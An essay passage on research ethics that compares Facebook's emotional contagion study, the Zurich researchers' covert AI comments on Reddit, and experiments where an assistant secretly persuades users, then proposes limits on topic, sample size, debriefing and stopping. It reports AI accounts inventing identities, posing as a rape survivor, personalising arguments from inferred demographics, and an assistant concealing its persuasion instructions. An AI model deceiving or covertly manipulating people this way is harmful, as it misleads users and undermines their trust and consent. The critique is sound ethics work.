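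According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics of the experiment. Kramer and his co-authors had written in the paper that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent, and that software had counted the words so that no researcher read anyone's posts. Cornell University, where the academics had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

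In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook and Kramer apologised. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) notes that the reaction to the study surprised its researchers, one of whom received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public.

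Some people defended Facebook's published experiment because they thought the criticism would backfire. KevinMD (2014) argued that Facebook's private experiments to make more money get less scrutiny than the studies it publishes, although they probably carry greater risks and bring fewer benefits to society. Meyer, Lantos and colleagues titled their comment in *Nature* "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground" (cited in Relias Media's *Special Report*). They had a point, but it supports reviewing the private experiments as well rather than excusing the published one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require independent ethics approval for all research on people, including research by companies.

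### The covert comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025), people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. University of Zurich researchers wanted to know whether an AI model could be as persuasive as a human (Alpert and Adams, 2025, *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*). Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone that the commenters were not human.

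For each post, the models wrote 16 replies, and another model helped pick the best. For some comments, software also guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity or personal experience, and every such claim was invented.

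The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended. In a message that the moderators published (copied in AI Incident Database's *META*, 2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

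The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission, which had approved a different plan. Casey Fiesler, who had studied the reaction to Facebook's experiment, called the Reddit study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell said the study also harmed the forum, because its members can no longer be sure they are arguing with people.

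The university warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The moderators answered that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. The university later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

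The rule that researchers should publish whatever they find is hardest to apply in this case. Withholding the results deters other researchers from doing the same, but it also means the people on the forum bore the risks for nothing. A journal could refuse the article while an archive holds the data for others to check, provided the researchers gain no publication from it.

Researchers could still have studied the question if the moderators had refused. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first, and OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. A downloaded copy can't show how real users would respond, but researchers can recruit volunteers to find out.

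### A general warning at enrolment

Velez and colleagues did recruit volunteers. Their consent form warned participants in general terms about persuasive information, but did not name the subject or say that the assistant would have hidden instructions. Because participants agreed to take part and were told of the general risk, the experiment is much easier to justify than the other two.

The warning may still have weakened the effect. If it did so by 48%, like the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the effect without it would have been

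0.034 ÷ 0.52 = 0.065 SD,

still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The people who had the open conversation had read the same form, so the warning can't easily explain the gap between the two. Researchers could measure its influence directly by randomly giving participants a general or a more specific warning.

Other experiments have withheld different information from participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes "authorized deception", in which people consented to the procedure without knowing that the AI model had a hidden incentive, and the researchers explained everything at the end. A company's users could agree to something similar if the consent form stated plainly that researchers would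 withhold the study's purpose until a given date.

Even with a good consent form, a participant may ask the assistant whether it has been told to persuade them. In tests by Velez and colleagues, DeepSeek kept its instructions confidential when asked. Denying an agenda is more deceptive than hiding it, so researchers should treat a direct question as a request to leave the treatment. Some of the most suspicious participants would then leave, and researchers would have to analyze them in their assigned groups, but they would not have lied to anyone who asked.

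### Topic, dose, debriefing and stopping

Studies of AI persuasion need more specific limits, because approval by an ethics board is not enough by itself. The Zurich experiment had approval, and the boards at Yale and Columbia exempted the basic-income experiment from full review.

Researchers should avoid topics that involve personal crises or decisions that people can't reverse. In their earlier experiment on social media and mental health, Velez and colleagues instructed the assistant to stop arguing and offer appropriate help if a user showed distress. They also set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations. The Zurich accounts posted invented stories of rape and trauma to win arguments.

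Elections are harder to avoid, because many people worry about assistants' effects on them. A trial could correct false beliefs about a ballot measure without favouring either side. Having the assistant argue against each participant's view can still favour one side. In the basic-income experiment, most participants started out in favour, so the assistant argued against the policy with 903 people and for it with 519.

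**Dose.** A study should expose no more people than it needs. By the formula in the previous section, detecting an effect of 0.02 SD takes

15.7 ÷ 0.02² = about 39,000 people per group.

Facebook's emotional contagion experiment had about 155,000 people in each group, four times as many as it needed to detect the effect. The researchers could not have known the size of the effect beforehand, but they could have started with fewer people.

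When a study might affect an election, researchers should plan for the largest plausible effect. Suppose 3,300 voters in one city each have a conversation that shifts support for a local measure by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation about basic income did. About 690 of them would change sides, moving the margin by nearly 1,400 votes. The same voters would matter far less if they were spread across a whole country. The 2020 team made a similar calculation before it began.

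Researchers should debrief participants by telling them what the study tested, which side the assistant argued and which claims were false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, every participant whom a model had urged to believe a conspiracy theory received a structured correction before leaving. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned whether their persuader had been human and, where possible, the correct answers to the quiz questions.

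Velez and colleagues' paper does not describe a debriefing. One would be useful because the social media experiment's effect on one factual belief was still detectable eight weeks later. But an early debriefing would have revealed the method to people who were about to enter the basic-income experiment.

Researchers who want to know how long persuasion lasts face the same difficulty. They can correct dangerous falsehoods immediately and explain the rest after the last survey. They also have to reach people who drop out. In the covert persuasion group, 268 of the 1,422 people did not answer the final survey, so an explanation on its last page would have missed them.

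Participants should then be able to withdraw their data, though this can bias the result. If 5% of the treated group withdrew, and their views had moved half a standard deviation further than the rest, the estimated effect would fall by 0.025 SD, which is most of the covert effect on basic income. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

The 2020 team registered a limit on harm to voting that would stop the study, and checked the data before election day. A committee independent of the company and the researchers should apply such a rule, so that neither can end a study because the results are embarrassing. Researchers should also need the committee's approval to change their method. The Zurich researchers changed theirs on their own.

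Checking for harm repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If the committee tests five times at the usual 5% threshold, it will find a significant effect about 14% of the time even when there is no harm, so it needs a stricter threshold for each check. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the estimated effect, because a study is most likely to stop when chance has made the harm look large.

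### Strict terms or no access

A company might decline to take part after reading this list. That would be a loss, since Wagner believes the 2020 academics could not have run their experiments without a company partner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of such partnerships, do not want to end them either.

Researchers can therefore agree to limits that readers can see and allow for, such as a narrow topic, a small sample or missing data on minutes of use, but they should refuse hidden ones, such as a secret right to edit the paper or unrecorded changes to the product. Meta's emergency changes could have done far less damage to the 2020 study's credibility if the paper had listed them.

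The law could make some of these terms compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets a regulator order a company to provide data, though not to run an experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to publish internal research after a set period, but acknowledge that companies might respond by doing less research. A milder law would require companies only to publish a list of the experiments they run on their users, without the results, so that outsiders would at least know what to ask for.

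A law could also use experiments that companies already run. When a company tests an update on randomly chosen users, a regulator could require it to record who received which version and to invite both groups to an independent survey. Researchers would get a randomised comparison without designing new persuasive material. A company could avoid the requirement by releasing updates to everyone at once, but it would lose a useful way of testing them.

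Compelling disclosure is also dangerous, because governments want to influence what people believe too. A state that can demand records of its citizens' political conversations could use them to find its opponents. The regulator should decide who gets access to the records, but should not see the conversations or choose the research questions.
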